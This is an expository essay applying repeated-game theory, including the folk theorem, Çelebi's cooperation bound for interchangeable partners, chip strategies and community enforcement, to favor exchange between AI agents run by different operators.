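# Favor exchange between AI agents: repeated games, interchangeable partners and lasting identity

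## Favors, repeated play and the folk theorem

Favor exchange means giving up time or resources to help someone in the expectation of help in return, with no agreed price and no contract that a court would enforce. Neighbors mind each other's children and coworkers cover each other's shifts on this basis. Economists study favor exchange with the theory of repeated games, which describes when people who expect to deal with each other again will keep promises that nobody can enforce. In principle the theory also applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence for a person or organization, their operator. Agents are now mostly built on large language models. They can lend each other computing power, share data or grant access to a tool, and their operators gain or lose as a result.

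Suppose two agents have different operators. One has processors that stand idle at night, and the other has a subscription to a live data feed. Occasionally the data agent gets a job too big for its own machines, and occasionally the compute agent needs an hour of the feed. The agent that helps may have to delay its own jobs or use up part of a metered quota, but the other agent gains much more than the helper loses. Both operators would do well if each agent always helped when asked.

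When the data agent asks for help, the agent with the idle processors has to give up processor time now, and it keeps whatever it got from the data feed last week whether or not it agrees. If its answer has no later consequences, an agent that serves only its operator's interest refuses. The data agent is in the same position when its turn comes, and if both foresee this, neither has a reason to start exchanging favors.

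### Why payment does not settle the matter

A favor is a service that the receiver does not fully pay for on the spot. It costs the giver c and is worth v to the receiver, with v greater than c. Immediate payment can replace favors when the buyer can see at once what it has bought. If the data agent paid for the processors as it used them, for example, neither side would owe the other anything. But Çelebi (2024) points out in *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* that firms often cannot observe the quality of a service, or cannot write it into a contract. A firm can then take the money and deliver a poor service, which is equivalent to withholding the favor.

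The trade in access to language models is a current example. Many customers reach these models through relays, third-party services that forward requests to the model the customer names. The customer cannot directly verify which model answered, so a relay can charge for an expensive model, run a cheap one and keep the difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three such services and found widespread differences from the official ones, as well as evidence that some of the endpoints made false claims about the model.

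Checking which model a relay serves has become cheap, but it is not conclusive. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that models tend to give certain answers when asked to pick a number, a letter or a color. Their test repeatedly asks the relay a few such questions and compares the distribution of answers with that from a source the auditor trusts. In trials with 16 models, it detected complete substitution at high rates with 250 requests, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit. But a relay that recognizes the test questions can send only those to the genuine model, and a change of settings can cause a false alarm. A buyer who cannot rule out these possibilities still depends partly on the seller's wish to keep a customer.

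Sellers also have to trust buyers when payment comes after delivery. Brugués (2026), in *Take the Goods and Run*, studies manufacturing suppliers in Ecuador whose customers can default on trade credit. Trade between a pair starts inefficiently small and approaches the efficient level as the relationship ages. Favors and purchases therefore differ partly in degree. Payment on the spot reduces what one side has at risk, but some risk remains wherever quality or later payment is in doubt.

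### A threshold for two players

In the standard model of a single request, one player asks for a favor and the other either provides it or refuses. If the other player provides it, the asker gets v and the giver gets −c. If the other player refuses, both get 0. This is called the "stage game", meaning the game that the players then repeat. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) used it to study favors in societies, and Çelebi builds on it. If the game is played only once, the player who is asked refuses, since 0 is better than −c, and the two players miss out on a joint gain of v − c.

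The same two players now meet every period. In each period, each player needs, with probability q, a favor that the other can provide. A player weighs the future by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a gain of 1 in the next period counts as δ today, a gain of 1 in the period after that counts as δ², and so on. δ may be less than 1 because the player is impatient or because the relationship may end before the next period. Laboratory researchers mostly rely on the chance of an ending. They tell subjects the probability of another round and then let chance end the game, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) describe in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

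Suppose both players follow a trigger strategy, in which each grants every favor until one of them refuses, after which both refuse forever. The threat is credible because refusing is each player's best response when they expect the other to refuse forever. We still need to check that a player who has just received a request prefers to grant it.

Granting costs c today. In every later period the player will need a favor with probability q and gain v, and will get a request with probability q and lose c, so the relationship is worth q(v − c) per period on average. Adding up the weights on all later periods gives δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Refusing saves c and forfeits the whole stream. The player therefore grants the favor if

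c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · q(v − c),

or, solving for the discount factor, if δ ≥ c / [c + q(v − c)].

This is a case of a more general rule that Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives for trigger strategies of this kind: the one-time gain from cheating must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times what the cheater loses per period afterwards. No other punishment would make the condition easier to meet here, because a player can always secure 0 by refusing every favor, and the trigger strategy already leaves a cheater with 0. If the inequality fails, no strategy will get two players to grant *every* favor.

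An example from Çelebi shows how demanding this is. Suppose a favor is worth v = 7 to the recipient and the provider loses c = 1. A player needs a favor with probability 0.15 in any period, and the partner can provide it with probability 0.25, so a usable occasion arises with probability q = 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, or about once in 27 periods. The relationship is then worth 0.0375 × (7 − 1) = 0.225 per period. A player helps only if the value of the future, 0.225 × δ/(1 − δ), is at least the 1 lost by helping, which requires a δ of at least about 0.816. The future is worth only 0.9 at δ = 0.8, so the player refuses, and about 1.28 at δ = 0.85, so the player helps.

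The threshold is high mainly because the occasions for favors are rare. If both players needed a favor in every period, with the same v and c, a discount factor of 0.143 would be enough. When occasions are rare, a player who grants a favor gives up c today for certain, but may not need a favor in return before the relationship ends. If a court imposed an expected penalty of 0.5 for refusing, a player would save only 0.5 by refusing instead of 1, and the threshold would drop to about 0.69.

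The inequality can also be read without fixing the length of a period. The quantity [δ/(1 − δ)] · q is the discounted number of times a player can expect to need this partner again, and it must be at least c/(v − c), which is one sixth in the example. Using shorter periods does not by itself raise this number, because agents that deal with each other by the second have a δ very close to 1 per second but also a tiny q per second. More occasions for favors within the life of the relationship do raise it.

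### What the folk theorem says

The two-player threshold is a simple case of the folk theorem, a family of results so named because game theorists knew of it before anyone published it. Stating it exactly takes a few definitions. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if the players can reach it on average by some mixture of actions. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is *subgame perfect* if that remains true from every point in the game onward, including after somebody has cheated, so that it doesn't rely on empty threats. A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible.

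Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved the version of the folk theorem that uses trigger strategies. Suppose some feasible payoffs are better for every player than those of a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those better payoffs on average. The proof is the same as the argument above for favors. Players take the agreed actions until someone deviates, then play that Nash equilibrium forever. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, relies on the same reasoning.

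Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, lowered the payoff each player must exceed from the one-shot equilibrium payoff to the minimax value. With two players, any feasible payoffs that give each more than the minimax value are the average payoffs of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor is close enough to 1. With three or more players, the same holds if the set of such payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. This condition makes it possible to reward one player without rewarding everybody, which matters because punishing can hurt the punishers, who then need a reward for going through with it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of three players who always receive identical payoffs, no subgame-perfect equilibrium brings their average below 1/4, however patient they are, although any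 two of them could hold the third to 0 in a single round.

When two agents trade favors, the versions of the folk theorem coincide, because the worst one agent can do to the other is refuse, and mutual refusal is also the equilibrium of the one-shot game. Sufficiently patient agents can therefore sustain any feasible arrangement that leaves both better off than no exchange.

The folk theorem covers even very lopsided deals. With v = 7 and c = 1, one agent could grant every request and have only one in five of its own granted. That agent still comes out slightly ahead, and it will go along with the deal if its discount factor is at least about 0.985. Mutual refusal is also a possible outcome at every discount factor, because if each agent expects the other to refuse whatever happens, refusing is the best response. The same is true of defection in Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a repeated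 prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Below a discount factor of 1/2, defection is the only possible outcome. At 1/2, cooperation becomes possible as well.

The folk theorem describes what patient players can sustain, but doesn't predict what they will do. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Jean Tirole's complaint that the many possible equilibria are "an embarrassment of riches", and their review of laboratory games finds that many subjects fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Someone or something has to get the players to expect the same equilibrium. Wolitzky, borrowing a phrase, calls the lack of such a coordinator the "missing choreographer" problem. Two agents whose operators have never spoken start with this problem.

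### What the theorem assumes

The proofs also need conditions that a villager or a family firm may meet more easily than a piece of software does.

One assumption is that the same players meet again. The term δ/(1 − δ) represents future dealings with this partner, and the threshold holds only if losing the partner means losing all of them. An agent loses less if it can get the same favor elsewhere, and it may not suffer the intended loss at all if it can return under a new name or if its operator replaces it.

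Players also need information about what the others did. In Çelebi's model, both sides know whether a partner was able to help, so they can tell inability from refusal. Degan, Li and Xie (2024), in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, study a harder case, in which a favor is sometimes easy and sometimes burdensome to grant, and only the giver knows which. Refusing a burdensome favor is efficient, but the partner cannot distinguish it from selfishness, so a strict trigger strategy would end a good relationship over it. Cooperation can still survive imperfect observation. Wolitzky reviews a folk theorem for players who all see the same noisy signal of each other's conduct, though they must be more patient when the signal is less informative. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) considers players who observe and talk only to their neighbors, and proves that the folk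 theorem holds if and only if the network would stay connected after losing any single member.

Observing a partner's behavior is useful only if the player remembers it. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, object that the classical theory gives its players infinite memory. Trigger strategies require much less, since a player only has to remember whether each partner has ever refused. But if someone wipes the memory of the player who was refused, the threat of punishment disappears.

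Cooperation can survive even if the game may end soon, as long as nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose both operators know that the data feed shuts down on 31 December. On that day an agent has no future favors to lose, so it refuses any request. On 30 December both know that refusal is coming anyway, so an agent loses nothing by refusing that day either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can last through most of a long but finite game if there is a small probability that one's partner is of a type that cooperates and retaliates regardless of its interest. But different assumptions about that type can support practically any outcome, which is the same difficulty as before.

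Finally, the punishment has to fall on whoever deviated. This is automatic in a pair, but in a group with noisy information the signals have to show who cheated. Wolitzky reports that if the signals are used only to reward or punish everyone together, the patience that cooperation requires rises almost exponentially with the size of the group. The theory also assumes that a "player" is a single entity that makes the choices, has a history and suffers the loss. With an AI agent, the program makes the choice and the operator bears the loss, and if a partner cuts off one running copy, the operator may still be free to send another.

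## Two-party enforcement when several partners can do the same favor

The two-player threshold applies when an agent that loses its partner cannot get the same favors from anyone else. An agent with ten suppliers of spare processor time can lose one and still get nearly all the help it needs, and the suppliers can work this out too. Under bilateral enforcement, the refused partner stops dealing with the refuser and nobody else reacts. Çelebi finds that this limits how many interchangeable partners an agent can keep, and that the limit can be very low.

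The latest version of the model is a working paper from June 2024. Çelebi's CV of October 2024 lists it under research papers rather than publications, and Çelebi's EconPapers entry still showed no journal version in April 2026.

### How the model works

The players form a network in which linked players exchange favors. In each period a player needs a favor with probability α. Each of its partners can then help with probability p, independently of the others. If several can help, one is chosen at random. That partner either grants the favor, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the asker's by v, or refuses. A refusal may bring an outside penalty γ, smaller than c, such as an expected fine from a court. Without a court, γ is 0. Players can also drop partners at the start of any period.

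Suppose an agent has two partners, each able to help a quarter of the time. When the agent needs a favor, a given partner is the only one able to help with probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Both are able with probability 0.0625, and then each is chosen half the time. So each partner does the favor with probability 0.219, compared with 0.25 if the agent had no one else to ask. How often two agents deal with each other therefore depends on what other partners they have.

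Çelebi looks for *stable* networks, in which the players can grant every favor and keep every link without anyone gaining by doing otherwise. Under bilateral enforcement, how a player treats a partner can depend only on the two players' past dealings with each other.

### Favors that only one partner can do

In the simpler case, favors are monopolistic. There are N players and N kinds of favor, and each player is the only one who can provide its own kind. One agent might hold the only license to a data feed, and another might have the only access to a certain laboratory robot. In each period, a player needs a given partner's specialty with probability α/N, and the partner is able to provide it with probability p, so both happen with probability αp/N. Each link is then worth (αp/N)(v − c) per period to each side, however many other links the two players have.

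Çelebi's Proposition 1 compares this value with the cost of one favor. If

c − γ ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (αp/N)(v − c),

the complete network is stable, so everyone can cooperate with everyone. If the inequality fails, the only stable network is the empty one. This is the two-player threshold again, with αp/N as the chance of an occasion. The number of partners a player already has does not appear in it, so the condition holds for every link or for none.

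With ten players and the familiar values v = 7, c = 1, α = 0.15, p = 0.25 and γ = 0, the switch comes at a discount factor of 0.978, so nobody helps anybody at 0.977 and all ten can help each other at 0.979. Çelebi finds this jump unrealistic because most people and firms have some partners but far from all possible ones. Earlier models in which every link has a fixed chance of being active, such as Jackson and colleagues', have the same jump. Çelebi thinks this is why researchers concentrated on punishment by the wider community.

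### Favors that any partner can do

Favors are substitutable when every player can provide every favor with the same probability p. Spare processor time is close to this, since an agent that needs an hour of computing usually does not care whose machine it runs on. If player i has dᵢ partners and all players grant all favors, i's average payoff per period is

uᵢ = αv[1 − (1 − p)^dᵢ] − Σⱼ αc[1 − (1 − p)^dⱼ]/dⱼ,

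where the sum runs over i's partners j. The first term is what i receives. The chance that none of its partners can help is (1 − p)^dᵢ, so i gets its favor in all other cases. The second term is what i gives. Partner j needs help with probability α and finds somebody able with probability 1 − (1 − p)^dⱼ, and each of j's dⱼ partners is equally likely to get the job.

An extra partner adds to what i receives only when that partner can help and no other partner can. For the nth partner, this happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1) p each time i needs a favor. With the values above, the first partner adds favors worth 0.2625 per period, and the ninth adds favors worth 0.026.

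Well-connected partners are also better for i, because they spread their requests over more helpers. A partner with no other links asks i for a favor with probability 0.0375 per period, while a partner with nine links does so with probability of about 0.015. Both are equally able to help i, so i gets the same help for less than half the work.

### The cooperation bound

Suppose a player has n partners, each of whom also has n partners, and one of the player's partners asks for a favor. Granting it lowers the player's payoff by c. Refusing avoids that loss but incurs the penalty γ and ends that one relationship.

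Losing the relationship costs the player αv(1 − p)^(n−1) p per period in favors that nobody else would have been able to provide. It also frees the player from helping that partner, which saves αc[1 − (1 − p)^n]/n per period. The difference starts to count from the next period, so it gets the weight δ/(1 − δ) and must be at least c − γ. Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives Çelebi's condition:

δαv(1 − p)^(n−1) p − δαc[1 − (1 − p)^n]/n ≥ (1 − δ)(c − γ).

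Adding partners makes the left side smaller as long as it is positive, and once it is negative it never turns positive again. The right side is a fixed positive number, so there is a largest n for which the condition holds, called the cooperation bound B*.

By Theorem 1, no stable network contains a player with more than B* partners. If any player exceeds this bound, the player with the most partners will refuse the next request. Its partners have no more links than it does, so they call on it at least as often as the condition assumes. The condition fails even if they have equally many links, which is the more favorable case.

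Çelebi's Proposition 3 shows that if a player can't gain by cheating any single partner, it can't gain by cheating several at once either, because each partner lost makes the remaining ones more valuable. So we only need to check each relationship separately.

Çelebi's first example uses the values of v, c, α, p and γ above and a discount factor of 0.99. With nine partners each, the left side of the condition is about 0.0108 and the right side is 0.01, so players grant favors. With ten, the left side is 0.0055 and they refuse, so B* = 9. In terms of today's payoff, a player who refuses a favor saves a cost of 1 but loses future benefits worth 1.08 with nine partners and only 0.55 with ten. Players with nine partners each need a discount factor of about 0.989 to cooperate, compared with 0.816 for a pair with no other partners.

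Çelebi proves in Proposition 4 that the bound rises with v, δ and γ and falls with c. In the example, a court that imposed a penalty of half the cost of the favor would raise the bound only from nine to ten.

### What happens when partners are nearly always available

Proposition 4 leaves out p, which may be the number that differs most between people and software. A neighbor is often busy or away, while an agent that grants access to a tool can do so at almost any hour. Setting p = 0.9 in the condition and keeping the rest of the example unchanged reduces B* from 9 to 2. This result, like the rest of this table, is calculated from the model and was not published by Çelebi.

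| Chance that a partner can help (p) | B* at δ = 0.99 | Highest B* at any δ below 1 | Requests met with B* partners at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 30 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 99% |

If each partner is available with probability p = 0.9, two partners can cover 99% of an agent's requests. A third partner would help only with the remaining 1%, when both of the others were unavailable, and in return the agent would have to do one in three of the favors that partner needs. The agent would lose more than it gained from this exchange, so it will not help the third partner even if it values the future almost as much as the present.

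This obstacle is different from the impatience that ruled out cooperation in the two-player game. When p is 0.25, greater patience or more favors per day can raise B* from 9 to 11, but no higher. An agent would gain 0.0111 per period from a twelfth partner's favors and lose 0.0121 by doing favors in return. Yet all agents would be slightly better off with twelve partners each than with nine, because they would get help with more of their requests. An agent that drops its twelfth partner keeps most of this benefit and leaves the work to that partner's other helpers. This doesn't contradict the folk theorem, which allows those helpers to punish the agent for dropping the partner, whereas bilateral enforcement does not.

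A low bound isn't necessarily bad for the agents, who get more of their requests met with two reliable partners than with nine unreliable ones. But it changes the shape of the network. If every agent has exactly two partners, the network consists of separate rings, and if every agent has one, it consists of separate pairs. *Efficient Partnership Formation in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Manea, 2018) assumes exclusive pairs, whereas in Çelebi's model they result from partners almost always being able to help.

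Here p is the share of time that a partner can do the favor, which may be less than the share of time its program is running, because a partner with no idle processors cannot lend any. For compute p might be well below 0.9, while for access to a database it could be close to 1. Very low availability can also prevent cooperation. In the example, an agent will not help even a single partner when p is below about 0.011. The formula assumes that the partners' availability is independent, but agents that rent machines from the same cloud provider may run short at the same time, and then extra partners are less useful as insurance than the formula implies.

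Çelebi shows that some limit on a player's number of partners still holds when players differ in what they can provide. Suppose each player either cannot provide a given kind of favor or can provide it with at least some minimum probability. In a stable network, each of a player's partners must then offer at least one kind of favor that few of that player's other partners can provide. An agent with many different needs can therefore have more partners than one that only needs compute.

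### Agents left with few partners

A network is stable if its existing links hold, so even the empty network is stable, because no one in it has a partner to refuse. To predict which links form, Çelebi uses *strong stability*, which allows any two players to form a link and drop other partners at the same time. A stable network is strongly stable if no two players can do this so that both would honor the new link, neither is worse off and at least one is better off.

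By Theorem 2, most players then reach the bound. Two players with the same number of partners, k, below B* would gain from linking with each other, so in a strongly stable network they must already be partners. Since each has only k links, at most k + 1 players can have exactly k partners. Adding up k + 1 for every k from 0 to 8 gives 45, so in the first example at most 45 players have fewer than nine partners, however large the network is.

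However, those few can be stuck. Çelebi draws a strongly stable network of 22 players in three closed groups, with each player linked to everyone else in their group. Players have nine partners each in the largest group, seven in the second and three in the smallest. With p = 0.25, the groups get 92%, 87% and 58% of their requests met, although all 22 players have the same costs, needs and patience.

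By the model's formula, a link between a player with three partners and a player with seven would be worth 9.3 in present value to the first but only 0.93 to the second. The second player already has plenty of help and would be taking on a partner with few others to ask. Since a favor costs 1, the second player would refuse the first request, and both players know this in advance. An agent that enters such a network late, with no partners, has the same problem even if it is as capable as everyone else.

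Payment can solve this problem. In Çelebi's version with transfers, the asker promises an expected payment for each favor and decides whether to pay at the same time as the partner decides whether to deliver, so payment also depends on wanting to keep the relationship. In the example, a payment of about 0.03 per favor from the poorly connected player would make the link worth honoring for both players. Proposition 5 shows that if at least B* players can make transfers, every player who can make them has exactly B* partners in any network that is strongly stable with transfers, so payment can raise players with fewer partners to the bound but not above it.

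### Compute-rich and compute-poor agents

So far all players have been alike. Now suppose that lending an hour of processor time has a cost of 1 for agents with many idle processors and 1.3 for agents with few. Çelebi uses these costs for rich and poor players in an account of favor networks after the Soviet Union, with v = 9, α = 0.1, p = 0.1, δ = 0.95 and γ = 0. The cooperation bound is 4 for the lower-cost players and 2 for the higher-cost players.

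The compute-rich agents can keep more partners, which makes them less demanding, so other compute-rich agents prefer them. A compute-rich agent that has reached its limit of four partners will swap a compute-poor partner for another compute-rich one when it can. According to Proposition 6, in large, strongly stable networks, the share of players who link only with players of an equivalent type approaches 100%. Two types are equivalent if they have the same bound, whatever the reason for it, so an agent could also end up in the lower group because it gets less out of each favor or because its operator is less patient.

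Under Proposition 7, if only the compute-rich agents can make payments, they separate completely from the compute-poor agents. Each compute-rich agent has four partners, all compute-rich, and each compute-poor agent has at most two, all compute-poor. In a network of equals, payments would help stragglers, but here they help the compute-rich agents partner with each other.

The difference in payoffs is much larger than the difference in costs. A compute-rich agent gets 34% of its requests met and earns 0.275 per period. A compute-poor agent with two partners gets 19% met and earns 0.146. Had it kept its two partners but been able to lend at the lower cost, it would have earned 0.152. So the higher cost directly explains only about 4% of the gap, and nearly all the rest comes from having fewer partners, though the higher cost is also what limits their number. (These figures follow from Çelebi's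 payoff formula. The paper itself splits the gap algebraically into higher costs, fewer partners and partners who ask more often.)

Small differences in cost need not split agents into separate groups, because each agent has a whole number of partners. With these values, a cost advantage has no effect until the lower-cost agents' cost falls to about 1.18, when they can keep a third partner. But in an extension where rich players provide more valuable favors at the same cost, even a slight advantage in value makes them deal only with each other, provided there are enough of them and they can make payments.

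Sorting depends on the favors being substitutable. A compute-poor agent with the only license to a useful data feed is in the monopolistic case for that favor, so a compute-rich agent has no reason to drop it for a partner with more processors.

### When a refusal may be an honest inability

Çelebi assumes that both sides can see whether a partner was able to help, which is a strong assumption for agents with different operators. An agent that asks for processor time and gets none cannot tell whether the other side's machines were busy or the other operator preferred to save them. It could ask for a usage log, but the other operator controls the log.

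In the first example a partner can't help three times out of four, so a player who treated every failure as a betrayal would soon have no partners left, but selfish partners would never do favors for a player who accepted every excuse. Çelebi acknowledges that the players would then need different equilibria, in which punishments occur even though nobody has cheated. An extra partner would still be less useful to a player who already has many, so the reason for the bound would remain.

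A separate group of two-player models drops the assumption. The economist Möbius introduced the first in 2001, in which the players keep a running balance of favors. Neither player has to judge the other's excuses, because a player who fails to help earns no credit, whatever the reason.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, analyze the simplest such scheme. In each period, at most one player has a dollar, which would be worth more to the partner, and only the player who has it knows. One player always owes the other a favor. When that player has a dollar, it gives it to the other player, who then owes the next favor. Until then, the player who is owed gives nothing, even if it has a dollar. The debtor could hide its dollar, but it would stay in debt and continue to receive nothing.

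With the numbers from the two-player example, where each player can give a favor with probability 0.0375 per period, this works if the discount factor is at least 0.816, the same threshold as for players who can see each other's ability to give favors. Players who can't see it lose half of the gains from cooperation, because at any time one of the two is off duty.

The two players can recover part of the loss by letting each other owe more favors. *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov 2018) studies *chip strategies*, in which each player starts with n imaginary chips. Whoever does a favor receives a chip from the other, and a player who has run out receives no more favors until it has done one. In the long run every division of the 2n chips is equally likely, so each player holds all of them, and stops giving, 1/(2n + 1) of the time. A third of the possible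 favors are therefore lost with two chips in total, and one in eleven with ten. Olszewski and Safronov prove that the loss can be made as small as one likes if the players are patient enough.

The players' patience limits how many chips they can use. A player that already holds many will not spend the next one for a long time, so it has little reason to earn it. Solving Olszewski and Safronov's equations for the example with δ = 0.99 gives a maximum of four chips, two for each player at the start. If there were five, a player holding four would keep its dollar rather than earn the fifth. With four chips, a fifth of the favors are lost in the long run, so two fairly patient agents that cannot check each other's excuses could still achieve about 80% of what is possible.

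Exchanging favors one for one isn't always the best rule. Hauser and Hopenhayn's *Trading Favors* lets the exchange rate between favors depend on the current balance and lets debts grow or shrink over time. Olszewski and Safronov report that Hauser and Hopenhayn's numerical solutions show quite large gains for some parameter values. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also find that debts should shrink. In their improved scheme, the player who is owed still gives a little, and the debt declines with each period in which nobody gives anything. In the example with δ = 0.99, the debtor owes a full favor at first and about three fifths of one after ten such periods. The decline gives the creditor a reason to keep helping, because what it is owed shrinks in a period when it pretends to have nothing to give.

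This scheme captures about 55% of the possible gains in the example, compared with 50% for the simple scheme and about 80% for four chips. It is more useful when players are less patient, because the example supports only one chip when the discount factor is below about 0.95. It also requires favors that can be divided, such as processor time, where an agent can lend 40 minutes instead of an hour. An agent usually cannot grant part of a login.

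Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also consider a harsher rule, under which both players risk punishment whenever neither gives anything. This rule can work better than a system of debts if at least one player is almost always able to give, because the players are then seldom punished when neither could have given. That might be true of two agents that constantly have something to offer each other. In the example, neither player has a dollar in 92.5% of periods, so both would risk punishment almost all the time.

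All of these schemes also require each player to know roughly how patient the other is. In *Essays in Favor-Trading*, Kalla studies the case where a player may be too impatient to cooperate and only that player knows whether they are. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, Kalla finds conditions under which patient players can distinguish themselves from impatient ones, but in symmetric equilibria they can do so only within a limited time.

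Chip strategies are less reliable beyond the case of two similar players. Olszewski and Safronov show that if the players' situations differ, a favor may have to earn a chip only with some probability, and that even this may be inefficient if a player's ability to help has more than two levels. Two agents with unequal compute would face the first problem, and an agent whose spare capacity varies from hour to hour would face the second.

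An agent with several interchangeable partners would have to keep a separate balance with each, a case these models do not cover. Çelebi's reasoning suggests that the balances would have to be smaller. In the example, an agent with one partner has a use for that partner's help about once in 27 periods, but an agent with nine depends on any particular one only about once in 266, because another partner can usually do the favor. A chip from any one of the nine is therefore worth much less, so the agent has less reason to earn it.

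## Enforcement by the rest of the network

An agent that is refused a favor can tell other agents. If they also stop helping the refuser, the refuser loses more than one relationship. This community enforcement can sustain favors that no pair of agents would exchange on their own.

### When third parties add nothing

Çelebi cites a 1990 result by Bendor and Mookherjee. In their setting, everyone deals with everyone else in every period, all relationships have the same payoffs, and what happens in one relationship does not affect the value of another. Punishment by third parties then adds nothing to what the refused partner could achieve alone.

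Suppose an agent has ten partners, each of whom asks for a favor every day. If only the refused partner reacts, the agent weighs what it saves by refusing one favor against the value of one relationship. If all ten react to any refusal, an agent that wants to cheat will refuse all ten on the same day, since it will lose them all anyway. It then saves ten times as much but loses ten relationships, so the tradeoff is the same.

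Wolitzky explains that this equivalence fails if relationships are unequal or if requests arrive one at a time, as requests for favors usually do. If one relationship is worth 1.5, another is worth 0.7, and a favor costs 1, only the first can sustain favors by itself. Together they are worth 2.2, more than the 2 an agent would save by refusing both partners. When requests arrive one at a time, an agent can save only c, the cost of one favor, by refusing today, however many partners it has, but it can lose every partner who hears about the refusal.

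### Contagion among strangers

Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) model a population of N players in which everyone meets a random partner each period and plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees only what the partner did, not who the partner is, so nobody can single out a cheater. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if everyone follows a *contagion strategy*, in which they cooperate until a partner defects, then defect against everybody.

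At first the number of defectors nearly doubles every round, because almost every defector meets someone who is still cooperating. In a population of 1,000, about 64% are defecting ten rounds after the first defection, and practically everyone is after 13. In a population of a million, defection takes about 24 rounds to spread that widely. The first defector soon meets only other defectors. Because defection spreads so fast, patience has to grow only with the logarithm of the population. Wolitzky reports that the strategies form an equilibrium when (1 − δ) log N is close enough to zero.

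However, a patient player who meets the first defection has a reason to ignore it, because defecting in response would spread the defection and soon hurt that player too. Ellison's solution was to soften the punishment, for example by letting everyone return to cooperation at random moments that all can observe. The punishment can be just harsh enough to leave a player indifferent about being the first to defect. A player who has already met a defector will then join in the punishment, because defecting becomes more attractive as more of the others defect.

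### Partners in common

Under contagion, the whole population suffers for what one player did. Jackson and colleagues looked for networks in which refusing a favor affects the two players involved and those close to them, but no one else. Their central idea is the *supported* link, a link between two players who have a partner in common.

In a three-agent example, X, Y and Z each offer a different kind of favor. As in the earlier two-player example, a link is worth 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.8 and doing a favor lowers an agent's payoff by 1, so no two of them would cooperate on their own.

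If all three agents are linked and X refuses Y, the link between them ends, and each has only its link to Z left. That link is worth 0.9 to X, less than the 1 it would save by refusing a request, so X would refuse Z's next request too, and so would Y. Z can work this out and stops helping both of them. Refusing Y therefore saves X 1 but loses it 1.8, so X does better to grant the request. The triangle holds at any discount factor above about 0.690, compared with 0.816 for a pair. If the favors were substitutable, X's two links would be worth 1.575 instead of 1.8, because Y and Z could sometimes help with the same request, but that is still more than the 1 X would save by refusing.

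Under a simpler rule, everyone would drop any agent that refuses anybody, and every network in which each agent has at least two links would then hold. Jackson and colleagues reject this rule because X has not refused Z, and Z would gain by continuing to deal with X, so Z's threat to drop X is not believable. In the triangle the threat is believable because the remaining links cannot survive on their own.

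They also require that only the common partners of the two players involved lose links. A ring of 100 agents fails this test. Each agent has two links, which is enough to deter it from refusing favors. But once one link breaks, the agents at its ends have only one link each, and they will refuse favors on it. Their neighbors then lose a link too, and this continues until every link in the ring is gone. Two triangles that share one agent pass the test, because if one triangle breaks up, the shared agent still has two links in the other.

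Together, the two requirements lead to what Jackson and colleagues call *social quilts*, networks made up of joined cliques. A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Each clique is just large enough that a member who refuses a favor would lose enough links to deter the refusal. The result assumes that the two players who fell out never renegotiate, while everyone else may. Wolitzky notes that a later model by Ali, Miller and Yang drops this assumption and rules out far fewer networks.

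### Getting the news to the other partners

Jackson and colleagues assume that everyone sees every refusal at once. If Z instead learns of X's refusal only when Z next deals with Y, or when X refuses Z too, then X can accept favors from Z until that point and return none. With the same values, the triangle then needs a discount factor of about 0.790, so this delay removes about four-fifths of the triangle's advantage over a pair.

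In 2013, Ali and Miller analyzed such delays in a model where partners meet at random times and nobody else sees what they do. They found that if each player can have only a limited number of partners, cliques sustain the most cooperation. In a clique, the victim's partners are also the offender's partners, so the news soon reaches those who can punish. In a related model, Wolitzky found that the players at the center of a network can sustain the largest contributions, since news of their cheating reaches more people sooner.

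Messages can spread news of cheating faster, but only if the players who have it want to pass it on. In later work, Ali and Miller studied permanent ostracism, in which everyone who learns of a player's guilt shuns that player forever. A victim that has lost a partner for good has fewer relationships to protect, so it may do better to keep quiet and cheat its next partner than to report the cheating. As a result, permanent ostracism supports no more cooperation than bilateral enforcement. Temporary ostracism can support more, because the victim expects to get its partner back.

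Reporting also depends on who is tempted to cheat. Ali and Miller (2021), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that if both sides of a trade are tempted, traders report truthfully only when the volume of trade is low. If only one side is tempted, the need for truthful reports does not limit the volume. Traders therefore gain a lot if one side moves first or if an outside authority guarantees one side's performance. Two AI agents could have the buyer pay in advance, so only the seller can cheat.

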